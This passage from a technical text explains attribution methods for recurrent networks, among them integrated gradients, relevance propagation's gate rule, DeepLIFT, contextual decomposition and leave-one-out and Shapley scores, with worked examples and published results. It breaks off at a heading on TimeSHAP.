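The choice of reference can change which input scores highest. With a reference of 0, the last input of the four-step recurrence has the highest score. If the inputs are sensor readings with a normal value of 1, the reference could instead be 1, 1, 1, 1. The first input then scores (4 − 1) × 0.125 = 0.375 and the other three score 0. Both sets of scores are complete, but those measured from 0 explain the size of the final state, while those measured from 1 explain why it differs from the usual 1.875.

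A reference of 0 is common, but its meaning depends on the data. In standardised sensor data, 0 is the average reading. In text, it is an embedding that matches no word. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes the reference for a heart recording as the absence of signal, but a doctor would be unlikely to consider a flat trace neutral.

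The path affects the scores whenever inputs interact. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the output is 2. Along the straight path from 0, both factors grow together and each scores 1. If the gate rises to 0.5 before the signal starts to rise, the output changes only while the signal rises, so the signal scores 2 and the gate scores 0, and these scores swap if the signal rises first.

A separate problem is that gradients can be noisy. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting gradients. With input noise of typical size 0.01, the average slope is 1, which describes the function much better.

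SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, does little to correct for saturation because the nearby slopes are usually small too. For tanh at 3, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the average slope only from 0.010 to 0.016. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) compared gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on film reviews classified by a bidirectional LSTM. Their comprehensiveness scores (higher is better) were 0.200, 0.198 and 0.265, respectively.

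### Why the scores of early steps fade

The gradient for an early input in a long sequence is a product of many derivatives. If most are below 1, the gradient shrinks towards 0. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argued that this also happens in LSTMs, despite the gates that help retain earlier information.

An LSTM's previous hidden state influences the next one through the three gates and the new content, and each of these routes includes a recurrent weight matrix. Ismail and colleagues assume that these terms die out over many steps, as they do when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1. What remains is the route through the memory cell:

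∂h_t/∂h_(t−1) ≈ o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c_t)) ⊙ f_t

They conclude that the forget gate f_t determines how much of an early input's score survives. That is right, but multiplying this expression over many steps exaggerates the fading. The memory passes from step to step without going through the output gate or the tanh, which act on this route only once, at the end:

∂h_T/∂c_t ≈ o_T ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c_T)) ⊙ f_T ⊙ … ⊙ f_(t+1)

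Suppose the forget gate is always 0.9 and the factor o ⊙ (1 − tanh²) is 0.5. After ten steps, the corrected product, which includes the 0.5 only once, is 0.17. Including it at every step would give 0.0003. How fast scores fade depends on the forget gate values the network has learned. Over 70 steps, a forget gate of 0.9 leaves 0.06 percent of the gradient, and one of 0.99 leaves 49 percent.

To test for fading, Ismail and colleagues generated series of 100 time steps with 100 features of random noise. They added 1 to a block of values in one class and subtracted 1 from the same block in the other, so only that block could reveal the class. The block covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They then measured the overlap between the absolute gradients and the absolute values of the input. The input includes noise outside the block, so even a perfect map would score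 well below 1. The table gives the overlap, with the network's accuracy in brackets:

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53%) | 0.000 (99%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (51%) | 0.000 (53%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 (100%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with attention over hidden states | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
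| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The bidirectional LSTM should have found the early block easily, because its backward half reads those steps last. It presumably failed because the classifier used only the output at the final position, where the backward half has read a single time step.

### Has the network forgotten, or is it saturated?

A small gradient for an early input can have two causes. If the network has forgotten the input, the small gradient is faithful. If the input still affects the prediction but passes through a saturated nonlinearity, the gradient correctly measures the prediction's sensitivity to small changes in the input but can mislead readers about how much the prediction depended on it.

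A time step's gradient can be small because the network forgot the input or because a unit saturated, and you can't tell which from the gradient alone. Suppose an input of 3 is multiplied by two forget gates of 0.1, so 0.03 reaches the output and the gradient is 0.01. In another network, the same input passes through a saturated tanh, which gives a gradient of 0.0099. Gradient times input is about 0.03 in both networks. But setting the input to 0 lowers the output by 0.03 in the network that forgets and by 0.995 in the saturated one.

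We can therefore tell them apart by making a large change to the early inputs, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the prediction changes. This works best when no later input repeats the evidence. In a review, for example, a later "dreadful" can repeat the evidence from an earlier "awful".

The synthetic data meet this condition, and accuracy shows whether the prediction depends on the block. With the early block, the plain LSTM was right 53 percent of the time, little better than guessing, so its low gradients there may be faithful. With the middle block, it was right 98.6 percent of the time, so its predictions must have depended on those steps. Yet the gradients missed them. The overlap was 0.000, and the map that Ismail and colleagues show for one example highlights only the last few steps, which were pure noise.

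Saturation could explain this, but only if it occurs in certain parts of the network. The final squashing function, σ, scales every time step's gradient by the same number. At a predicted probability of 0.998, its slope is 0.002, so all the gradients are small but their order is unchanged. This scaling does matter when comparing gradients between sequences, or when using a measure that depends on the size of the scores, like this overlap. The max-pooling LSTM, which takes the largest value of each hidden component over time, had almost no overlap even for the late block, so fading can't be its only problem. To hide early steps in particular, saturation must affect them more than later ones. This can happen in an LSTM when a memory component that holds strong early evidence is saturated while other components still respond to recent noise.

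Ismail and colleagues came closest to this kind of test with an experiment on brain scans. The network had to identify which task a person was doing from a recording of the task followed by a rest period. Networks that saw only the rest period did no better than chance. Yet more than 70 percent of the input values ranked in the top tenth by the plain LSTM's gradients came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the values that scored highest for a second network, which had input-cell attention, lowered it by 6 percent. The plain LSTM had therefore used inputs that its own gradients ranked too low. So forgetting can't fully explain the low scores, but this doesn't prove that saturation caused them.

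### Shortening the route to early inputs

Input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, changes what the LSTM reads. At step t, the cell reads a weighted combination of all the inputs up to that point instead of x_t alone:

A_t = softmax(W_2 tanh(W_1 X_tᵀ)), M_t = A_t X_t

The rows of X_t are the inputs so far, and each row of A_t is a set of attention weights over them. In the experiments, the cell received the average of the rows of M_t, a vector the same size as a single input. The last time step is then directly connected to every input, so the gradient no longer has to pass through dozens of forget gates. Applying the change only to the last ten steps made the scores last longer, but they still faded eventually.

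The table shows a clear improvement, but only for the changed network. The change doesn't reliably help when combined with other designs. Adding it to the LSTM with attention over hidden states raised the overlap for the early block from 0.048 to 0.124, but lowered it to 0.014 for the middle and late blocks. When the block's position varied between series, the network with input-cell attention was right only 78 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for attention over hidden states.

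Saliency-guided training keeps the network's design and changes how it learns. For each batch of training examples, Ismail and colleagues compute the gradients, mask the inputs where they are lowest, and train the network to give nearly the same prediction as before:

loss = classification loss + λ · KL(prediction on the original ‖ prediction on the masked input)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Setting λ = 1 worked well throughout. In time series, the mask replaces low-gradient values with random ones from the feature's normal range. In text, it replaces a word with the previous high-gradient word. If the network relies on an input with a low gradient, masking that input changes the prediction and raises the loss. The network can reduce this loss by giving the input a larger gradient or by relying on it less, so training may change which inputs the network uses as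 well as how well the gradients reflect that use.

This training needs twice the memory, and for one image classifier it took about 155 minutes instead of 47. On film reviews, it raised the comprehensiveness of the bidirectional LSTM's gradients from 0.200 to 0.240, and of its integrated gradients from 0.265 to 0.306. Some of the gain may come from training the network on masked inputs rather than from better scores. Results were weaker on fact checking and language inference, where keeping random words preserved the predictions better than keeping the words selected by any of the gradient methods, with or without the new training.

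Ismail and colleagues also repeated the test with early, middle and late blocks, and report that the new training removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps. Their results on ten other synthetic datasets are much less encouraging. The table gives the difference from random scores, where precision reflects how many of the high-scoring inputs were informative and recall how many of the informative inputs scored high:

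| LSTM scores minus random scores | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, gradients | −0.113 | −0.119 |
| Precision, integrated gradients | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| Recall, gradients | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| Recall, integrated gradients | 0.062 | 0.121 |

After the new training, the LSTM's precision was still worse than random, even with integrated gradients. Averaging gradients along a path therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, although we can't tell from these figures how much of the shortfall comes from inputs that the LSTM ignored.

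### Integrated gradients for time series

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, object to the usual path on two grounds. When the reference is 0, the path scales every reading in the series by the same factor, so a fall from 80 to 40 becomes, for example, a fall from 8 to 4. Because this preserves the pattern, the scores never reflect what happens when the relationship between time steps breaks down. The scaled series may also lie outside the data distribution, where the gradients are unreliable.

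Their method leaves some readings at their actual values while it scales the others. A mask M contains 1 for the readings to scale and 0 for those to keep, and the points on the path become

z(α) = α (M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

The readings to keep form random segments, each a run of consecutive readings from one sensor, because an isolated reading says little about a pattern in time. In full, the procedure is:

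1. For each point on the path, choose a fresh set of segments. The default for 48 hours of hospital data is 50 segments, each 10 to 48 hours long.
2. Keep the readings in those segments and multiply the rest by α.
3. Compute the gradients, and discard those of the readings that were kept.
4. Average each reading's remaining gradients and multiply by the reading.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores aren't complete. In the example with a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 4, scaling both factors gives each a score of 1. Scaling only one gives that factor a score of 2. If the mask keeps the other factor half of the time, each factor's score averages 1.5, and the scores add up to 3, though the output is 2.

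When the mask keeps every reading except one, that reading's score equals its leave-one-out score, the change in output from setting it to 0. TIMING's scores are therefore between a share of the output and a removal score. This should help it in tests that replace readings with 0, such as one of Jang, Kim and Yang's.

They also propose new tests. Earlier studies removed all the highest-scoring readings at once, but if one raises a probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both may change nothing. Cumulative prediction difference, or CPD, removes readings one at a time, from the largest absolute score downwards, and adds up the changes:

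CPD = Σ_k ‖F(x_k) − F(x_(k+1))‖₁

Here x_k is the series without its k highest-scoring readings, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. A higher CPD is better. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) removes the lowest-scoring readings first, and a lower value is better.

Which method performs best depends on the test. The table shows results for a GRU that predicts deaths in intensive care from 32 measurements an hour in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The Extrmask method learns which readings to mask and what to replace them with.

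| Method | CPD, 50 readings removed | Comprehensiveness, 20% removed at once | Predictions unchanged, 20% removed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.001 | 97.4% |
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.004 | 97.5% |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.234 | 93.2% |

Extrmask is far ahead when the readings are removed together, but well behind on CPD. Jang and colleagues attribute its success on the older measures to selecting readings that all push the prediction in the same direction. In their supporting experiment on integrated gradients, they ranked readings by signed score instead of absolute score. This reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same after 10 percent of readings were removed from 97.4 to 85.5 percent, but it also lowered CPD from 0.342 to 0.248. They acknowledge that an order that alternates between positive and negative contributions can inflate CPD too.

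TIMING had a higher CPD than integrated gradients on all six real datasets. These are the results for a GRU after removing 10 percent of the readings and replacing them with averages:

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | TIMING |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| Physical activity | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Boiler faults | 0.759 | 1.259 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.052 | 0.057 |
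| Semiconductor wafers | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezers | 0.405 | 0.409 |

The gains are large on the boiler and wafer datasets, but on the other four they are about the size of the standard errors or smaller. In an ablation on MIMIC-III with zeros as replacements, keeping random single readings raised CPD from 0.342 to at most 0.354, and keeping segments raised it to 0.366. The standard errors were about 0.02, so the evidence that segments matter is slight on that dataset. TIMING also improved CPD for a convolutional network, from 0.925 to 1.173, and for a transformer, from 0.103 to 0.109.

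On synthetic data with known informative inputs, other methods did better than TIMING. On one dataset, TIMING scored 0.926 on the precision measure and 0.434 on the recall measure, while Extrmask scored 0.978 and 0.745. Jang and colleagues reply that a model need not use the inputs that generated the labels. That is a fair point, but the case for TIMING then depends mostly on CPD.

CPD has the same weakness that TIMING criticises in integrated gradients, because replacing readings with 0 or an average can also produce off-distribution inputs. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all three of TIMING's, measured this for an LSTM on MIMIC-III. CPD was 28.12 with zeros, 14.85 with averages and 12.98 with the previous reading carried forward. An estimate of how unusual the altered series were fell from 0.840 to 0.222 and 0.093. Carrying the previous reading forward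 removed more than half of the effect measured with zeros, but some of that drop may occur because the previous reading often contains much the same information as the one it replaces.

### Newer references and paths

Kim and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to models that monitor a patient continuously. These models use only a recent window of measurements, and doctors often want to know why the estimated risk has changed since the last prediction. The adapted method, SWING, uses an earlier window as the reference and moves towards the current one through the real windows in between, instead of scaling the measurements down to 0. It averages over paths from two reference windows so that the scores add up exactly to the change in the prediction. Kim and colleagues report that it outperformed the alternatives across several datasets and kinds of network.

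SWING gives a score of 0 to a reading that has stayed constant throughout these windows. That is correct for explaining a change, but if a patient's blood pressure has been dangerously low all day, the scores won't show that the low pressure is keeping the risk high.

*What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026), a paper on networks that locate actions in video, describes several other methods that change the path or the reference. Guided IG uses the gradients to choose the path, and Spectral IG restores the frequency components of a signal in order. Expected Gradients averages over many references taken from the data, which avoids relying on a single one but makes the scores depend on which examples the researcher includes.

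*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) objects to giving each reading one score. It argues that a temporal model's reasoning depends on how a value at one time influences other variables later, and that separate scores can't represent this influence, even when they come from methods designed for time series. The paper proposes a stricter criterion of faithfulness that includes these dependencies, but leaves open how to build a method that meets it.

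## How can a prediction be divided among time steps when gates multiply the signal?

Relevance propagation divides the output score among the inputs, while gradients start from the score's slope. Bach and colleagues devised relevance propagation in 2015 for feed-forward networks such as image classifiers. The method sets the output unit's relevance to its score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. A word's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its embedding's components.

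Most units compute a weighted sum, z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j, and the usual rule divides the relevance R_j of such a unit in proportion to the terms of the sum:

R_i = Σ_j z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

If three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a unit whose value is 4, and the unit has a relevance of 8, the inputs receive 6, 4 and −2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the biases and the stabiliser, a small constant ε, absorb. A bias b_j receives a share that isn't passed on, because nothing feeds into a bias. Without ε, inputs contributing 3 and −2.9 would receive 30 and −29 from a unit with a relevance of 1. With ε = 0.1, they receive 15 and −14.5, and half of the relevance is lost.

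The relevance passes through a squashing function unchanged, so an input of 3 to a tanh receives the full output of 0.995, whereas gradient times input gives it 0.030. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, compares this to dividing after-tax income between two jobs. Suppose one job pays 300 and the other 100, and the worker keeps 320 after tax. The jobs supplied 240 and 80 in proportion to gross pay. This division is a convention. If higher incomes are taxed at higher rates, giving up the second job would cost the worker less than 80.

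### The gate rule

An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and a product has no separate terms to credit, as a sum does. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the resulting 2 to attribute to each. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

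They argued that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A gate near 0 makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the weighted sum above it and has little to pass on to the signal. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add that the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

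They also derive the rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point. They model the relevance of the product as σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · c, where z_g and z_s are the inputs to the gate and the signal and c is a constant, and expand it around the nearest point where it equals 0. Since σ never reaches 0, the product is 0 only when z_s is 0, and the nearest such point has the same z_g. Because z_g doesn't change, the gate's term in the expansion is 0. The derivation is sound, but the choice of point determines the result. Comparing the gate with a typical value instead of its actual one would give it a share of the relevance.

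Other researchers have divided the relevance between the two factors. The table shows the gate's share followed by the signal's, when the relevance equals the product:

| Rule | Gate 0.5, signal 4 | Gate 0.9, signal −1 |
|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 and 2 | 0 and −0.9 |
| In proportion to the values | 0.22 and 1.78 | 8.1 and −9 |
| In proportion to the absolute values | 0.22 and 1.78 | −0.43 and −0.47 |
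| Equally | 1 and 1 | −0.45 and −0.45 |

The proportional rule treats the factors as if the network had added them, and its shares become very large when the gate and the signal sum to nearly zero. Equal division halves the relevance of old content at every forget gate, even when the gates are all 1 and the memory passes through unchanged. After ten steps, the content would keep about a thousandth of its relevance.

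### Evidence from film reviews

Arras and colleagues tested the gate rule on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The LSTM's accuracy was 46.3 percent across the five classes and 82.9 percent when separating only positive from negative.

They ranked the words of all 2,210 test sentences by their relevance to the class "very positive". The top words included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", and the bottom words included "wrong", "n't" and "forgettable". Ranking by the squared gradient norm, which has no sign, put "broken-down" and "lackadaisical" near the top. The sensible word lists are evidence only that the relevance scores are plausible.

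Deleting words provides better evidence. In one experiment, up to five words were deleted from each of 1,849 sentences by setting their embeddings to 0. Words were deleted in decreasing order of relevance to the true class if the model had classified the sentence correctly, and in increasing order if it hadn't. Relevance propagation changed accuracy the most in both cases. A variant that also distributes the relevance of the biases, which keeps the total constant, did slightly worse, so exact conservation doesn't guarantee a better ranking of words.

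The gate rules did very differently in the 2019 deletion test by Arras and colleagues, where random deletion scores 0 and brute-force removal based on probabilities scores 100:

| Score | Removing words for the true class | Removing words against it |
|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| In proportion to the values | 15 | 11 |
| In proportion to the absolute values | −1 | −1 |
| Equally | −3 | 3 |
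| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |

Two of the sharing rules did no better than chance. The rule that gives everything to the signal nearly matched brute-force removal for words that supported the true class. It scored only 49 for opposing words, but a removal score based on the class score instead of the probability reached only 50, so the shortfall probably comes from ignoring the other classes' scores. Deleting a word removes its effect on the gates as well as its content, so these results suggest that words acting mainly through gates were too rare in these sentences to spoil the ranking. The rule also did better than the sharing rules on arithmetic tasks with known answers.

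The rule assigns no relevance to gates, but it can still capture some interactions between words. The new content at each step, g_t, depends on the previous hidden state, so part of its relevance is passed back to earlier words. In 1,745 phrases like "not very good" that the model classified as negative, the average relevance was +2.74 for the negation, −0.34 for the intensifier and −2.00 for the positive word. In phrases like "very good" that it classified as very positive, the intensifier scored +1.1 and the adjective +4.5.

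### A step that erases the memory

The rule can give the wrong impression when a time step matters mainly because of what it does to a gate. Consider a memory cell with one component, no squashing function and a forget gate that depends only on the current input:

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + x_t

The inputs are 5, 1 and 1. The forget gate is 0.9 at step 2 and 0.1 at step 3, so the memory goes from 5 to 5.5 and then to 0.1 × 5.5 + 1 = 1.55. The rule credits the three inputs with 0.45, 0.1 and 1, which add up to the output.

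Suppose we blank step 3, so that its input is 0 and its gate returns to a resting value of 0.9. The output becomes 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95. Step 3 therefore lowered the output by 3.4, because it wrote 1 into the memory but erased 4.4 by closing the gate. The rule still credits it with +1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.55 |
| Equal division | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.28 | 1.55 |
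| Output minus output with the step blanked | 0.45 | 0.10 | −3.4 | −2.85 |

The second row credits each gate's share to the step at which the network computed the gate. Equal division makes the error worse, because it treats the nearly closed gate as if it helped produce the 0.55 that got through. None of the sharing rules in the first table can correct the sign, because the gate and the memory are both positive and so both receive positive shares.

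Whether the gate rule is unfaithful depends on how one interprets its scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* defines their meaning precisely.

This 2025 paper proves that giving all the credit to the signal when a gate multiplies it is equivalent to computing gradient times input with the gate held constant. With both gates fixed, the example's output is 0.09 x_1 + 0.1 x_2 + x_3, and the rule gives the exact terms of that sum. These terms correctly measure how much of the final memory came from what each step wrote, but not how much each step changed the output, because the inputs also set the gates. RETAIN's contribution formula for health records has the same limit because it holds the attention weights fixed.

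This distinction matters to anyone who wants to act on the scores. In *XNAP*, Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues (2020) apply the gate rule to an LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process, and they want analysts to use the scores to find ways to intervene. In their example, the activity "Add details" has high relevance to the predicted activity "Decline application". An analyst deciding whether to change that step needs to know how the prediction would differ without it, which is the blanking question.

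### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT compares every unit's value with its value on a reference input, and divides the difference in the output among the differences in the inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replace each slope with a ratio of differences, Δy/Δx, and multiply these ratios backwards through the network as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. For the tanh with an input of 3, this gives the full 0.995, as integrated gradients do, but needs only one backward pass. The scores again depend on the reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that using several references may be best in some cases.

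*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version with a rule for products that does give gates credit. When both factors differ from their references, the product contains a term that depends on both differences, and the rule gives half of it to each factor. In the erasing example, with all inputs 0 and both gates 0.9 as the reference, the three steps score 2.25, 0.5 and −1.2. The scores still add up to 1.55, and step 3's score now has the right sign. It is less negative than −3.4 because the rule subtracts only half of the erased 4.4 from step 3's score and the other half from the scores of the earlier steps.

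Arras and colleagues nevertheless left DeepLIFT out of their comparison, noting that it had not been designed for products and that its use in recurrent networks was an open question. They report that Poerner and colleagues had combined DeepLIFT's ratio rule with the gate rule, a combination that also gives gates no credit, and found that it performed about as well as relevance propagation.

### Scoring phrases and interactions

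The 4.4 in the example belongs to step 3 and the earlier steps jointly, since closing a gate erases nothing if the memory is empty. Contextual decomposition, from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, can measure such joint effects. A user chooses a phrase, and the method splits every hidden state and memory cell into a part β due to the phrase alone and a part γ that involves anything else:

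h_t = β_t + γ_t, c_t = β_t^c + γ_t^c

The calculation runs forwards through the sequence:

1. Split each gate and each new content vector into one part for each of its sources: the current word, the phrase so far, the rest so far and the bias.
2. Multiply out the products of gates and signals, which turns each one into a sum of smaller products.
3. Add the products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and one bias, to β. Add all the others to γ.
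4. Split the tanh of the memory cell in the same way, and multiply both parts by the output gate, which the method leaves whole.
5. At the end, multiply β_T by the final layer's weights to get the phrase's score.

A squashing function of a sum doesn't split exactly into one part for each term, so the method averages over the orders in which the terms could arrive. With terms y_1 and y_2, the part for y_1 is

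½ [tanh(y_1) + tanh(y_1 + y_2) − tanh(y_2)]

For y_1 = 2 and y_2 = 1, the two parts are 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to tanh(3) = 0.995 after rounding.

In the erasing example, the forget gate at step 3 is a bias of 0.9 plus −0.8 from the input. Step 3 alone scores 1, because its effect on the earlier memory involves other steps and goes into γ. Steps 1 and 2 together score 4.95, which is the output with step 3 blanked. All three steps together score 1.55. The interaction between step 3 and the first two steps is therefore 1.55 − 4.95 − 1 = −4.4, which is the amount that step 3 erased.

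A heat map of single-step scores would not show this. The steps score 4.05, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 5.95 instead of 1.55, and step 3 again appears to have raised the output. A user has to compute the scores of phrases to see what the gate did.

Murdoch and colleagues used such differences to look for negation in an LSTM trained on film-review sentences. For phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", they subtracted the scores of the negation and of the negated phrase from the score of the whole. The resulting interaction scores clearly differed between negations that made a phrase positive and those that made it negative. With leave-one-out scores, the two groups overlapped around 0. This is good evidence that the method detects something the network does with negation, although the researchers sorted the phrases by human labels.

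Their other comparisons are harder to interpret. In a restaurant review containing "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Murdoch and colleagues count this against the other methods, but "favorite" could actually have lowered the review's score if the network had learned that a past favourite is a bad sign. Leave-one-out would include that effect because it measures a word's effect in its context, while contextual decomposition scores a phrase without its interactions with the rest of the text.

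They also selected reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. The standard was again human labels for phrases, so the test measures how plausible the scores are. In a third test, they correlated each method's word scores with the word weights of a logistic regression. Contextual decomposition had the highest correlation on film reviews (0.76, against 0.72 for integrated gradients) but not on Yelp reviews. Arras and colleagues object that the regression ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use.

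In their own deletion test, contextual decomposition scored 92 for supporting words and 36 for opposing ones, behind the gate rule's 97 and 49. It also failed one of their arithmetic tasks, and they suspect that saturated gates made the splits inaccurate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies another source of error in how the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words. Contextual decomposition also takes more computation. It needs a separate forward pass for each phrase, so scoring every word takes one pass per word, while relevance propagation scores them all with one forward and one backward pass.

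### Which noun does the verb agree with?

Hao used relevance propagation with the gate rule to study how an LSTM language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. The model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on English Wikipedia. After "The keys on the table", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". It could do so by finding the subject, "keys", or by relying on accidental patterns in its training text.

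Hao started the backward pass from the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, so that each word's relevance showed how far it favoured the correct form. If the model finds the subject, the subject should have the largest relevance in absolute value. The table gives percentages for five of the ten sentence types:

| Sentence | Correct verb form preferred | Subject has the largest relevance |
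|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100 | 65 |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84 | 32 |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87 | 46 |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69 | 16 |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99 | 25 |

The two percentages had a correlation of 0.65 across the ten types. Hao concluded that identifying the subject is crucial to the model's success, except in sentences like the one about the officers. In those sentences, the second noun and its verb had more relevance than the subject, and the model did little better than chance. In sentences with two verbs, the first verb and the word "and" had high relevance. Hao considers relying on them a sound alternative strategy, because two joined verbs normally share a subject.

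The evidence for Hao's conclusion is suggestive at best. The correlation rests on only ten sentence types, and the alternative strategy shows that the model can be right without giving the subject the most relevance. In the simplest sentences, the model sees only "The senators" before the verb, so in 35 percent of cases the largest relevance must have gone to "The", which is the same for singular and plural nouns. Hao suggests that the determiner adjusts the strength of the noun's signal. Relevance propagation may also have assigned the credit to the wrong word, and the relevance scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

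The gate rule also limits the conclusion because it gives a word no relevance for helping to set the gates. To choose the verb after "The surgeon in front of the ministers", the model has to retain the singular number of "surgeon" while it processes the plural "ministers". An LSTM can protect its memory by closing the input gate and keeping the forget gate open. The scores can indicate which words supplied the information about number, but they could miss words that helped to preserve it.

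Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) applied the rule to longer outputs in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*. They trained an LSTM with attention to summarise news articles and computed a separate relevance map for each of the first 50 words of a summary. The 50 maps were almost identical, even though the attention weights changed drastically from word to word. Blocking the relevance that passed through the attention layer made little difference, so most of the relevance had passed through the state that the encoder sends to the decoder, which writes the summary. Tuckey and colleagues take this as a sign that the network made little use of attention. But they also treated attention weights as gates, so the maps assign no relevance to words for changing where the network attended.

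They checked the maps by averaging the absolute relevance over the 50 words and deleting either the most or the least relevant words from the article. For one article, deleting the top 7 percent reduced the summary to a repeated placeholder for unknown words, while deleting the bottom 7 percent left it readable. For another, they saw no clear difference between the two deletions. The first article's map looked no more convincing than the second's, although only the first passed the check. The original summaries were poor, which makes differences between the deletions hard to judge.

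## What does removing a time step show?

A simple way to find out whether a prediction needed a time step is to remove the step and run the model again. The leave-one-out score, also known as occlusion, is the resulting difference in the output F:

LOO_t = F(x) − F(x without step t)

A positive score means the step raised the output. Scoring every step takes one model call per step, plus one for the original sequence, and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

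The formula leaves open what "without" means. In the four-step recurrence h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t, the inputs 4, 1, 1, 1 give a final state of 2.25. Here are five ways to remove the second input:

| What happens to step 2 | New sequence | New output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank it with 0 | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Replace it with the average, here 1 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Delete it and close the gap | 4, 1, 1 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
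| Replace it with a likely value after a 4, say 3 | 4, 3, 1, 1 | 2.75 | −0.5 |
| Repeat the previous reading | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3 | −0.75 |

All five scores are correct, but they measure different things. Blanking the reading shows how much it added to the final state, and replacing it with the average shows the effect of its difference from a normal reading. Replacing it with the likely value shows the effect of getting a 1 where a 3 was more likely, and repeating the previous reading shows the effect of the drop from 4 to 1. Deleting the step also moves the 4 one step closer to the end, so the 4 decays less, and the score combines this change with the loss of the reading.

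### Redundant evidence and Shapley values

Leave-one-out scores can miss redundant evidence. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 when a review contains "awful" or "dreadful", and 0 otherwise, removing either word from a review that contains both doesn't change the output, so both words score 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem by adding the words one at a time to an empty review. Each word gets credit for the change it causes when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders:

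| Order | Credit to "awful" | Credit to "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|
| "awful" first | 1 | 0 |
| "dreadful" first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

For n steps, the Shapley value of step i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of steps that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the steps in S are present. The values always add up to the difference between the full output and the output with every step removed.

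Shapley values also give sensible scores for the memory cell in which the third step erased most of what the first two had written. Blanking the steps in every combination gives scores of 2.25, 0.5 and −1.2 for the three steps, the same as the early version of DeepLIFT.

But each word would also get a Shapley value of ½ if the classifier output 1 only when both words were present. In that case, leave-one-out would give each word a score of 1. Leave-one-out scores can therefore show whether either word could replace the other, which the Shapley values alone can't.

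The larger problem is that the formula requires the model's output for every combination of steps. A sequence of n steps therefore takes 2^n model calls, which is more than a million when n is 20.

### TimeSHAP

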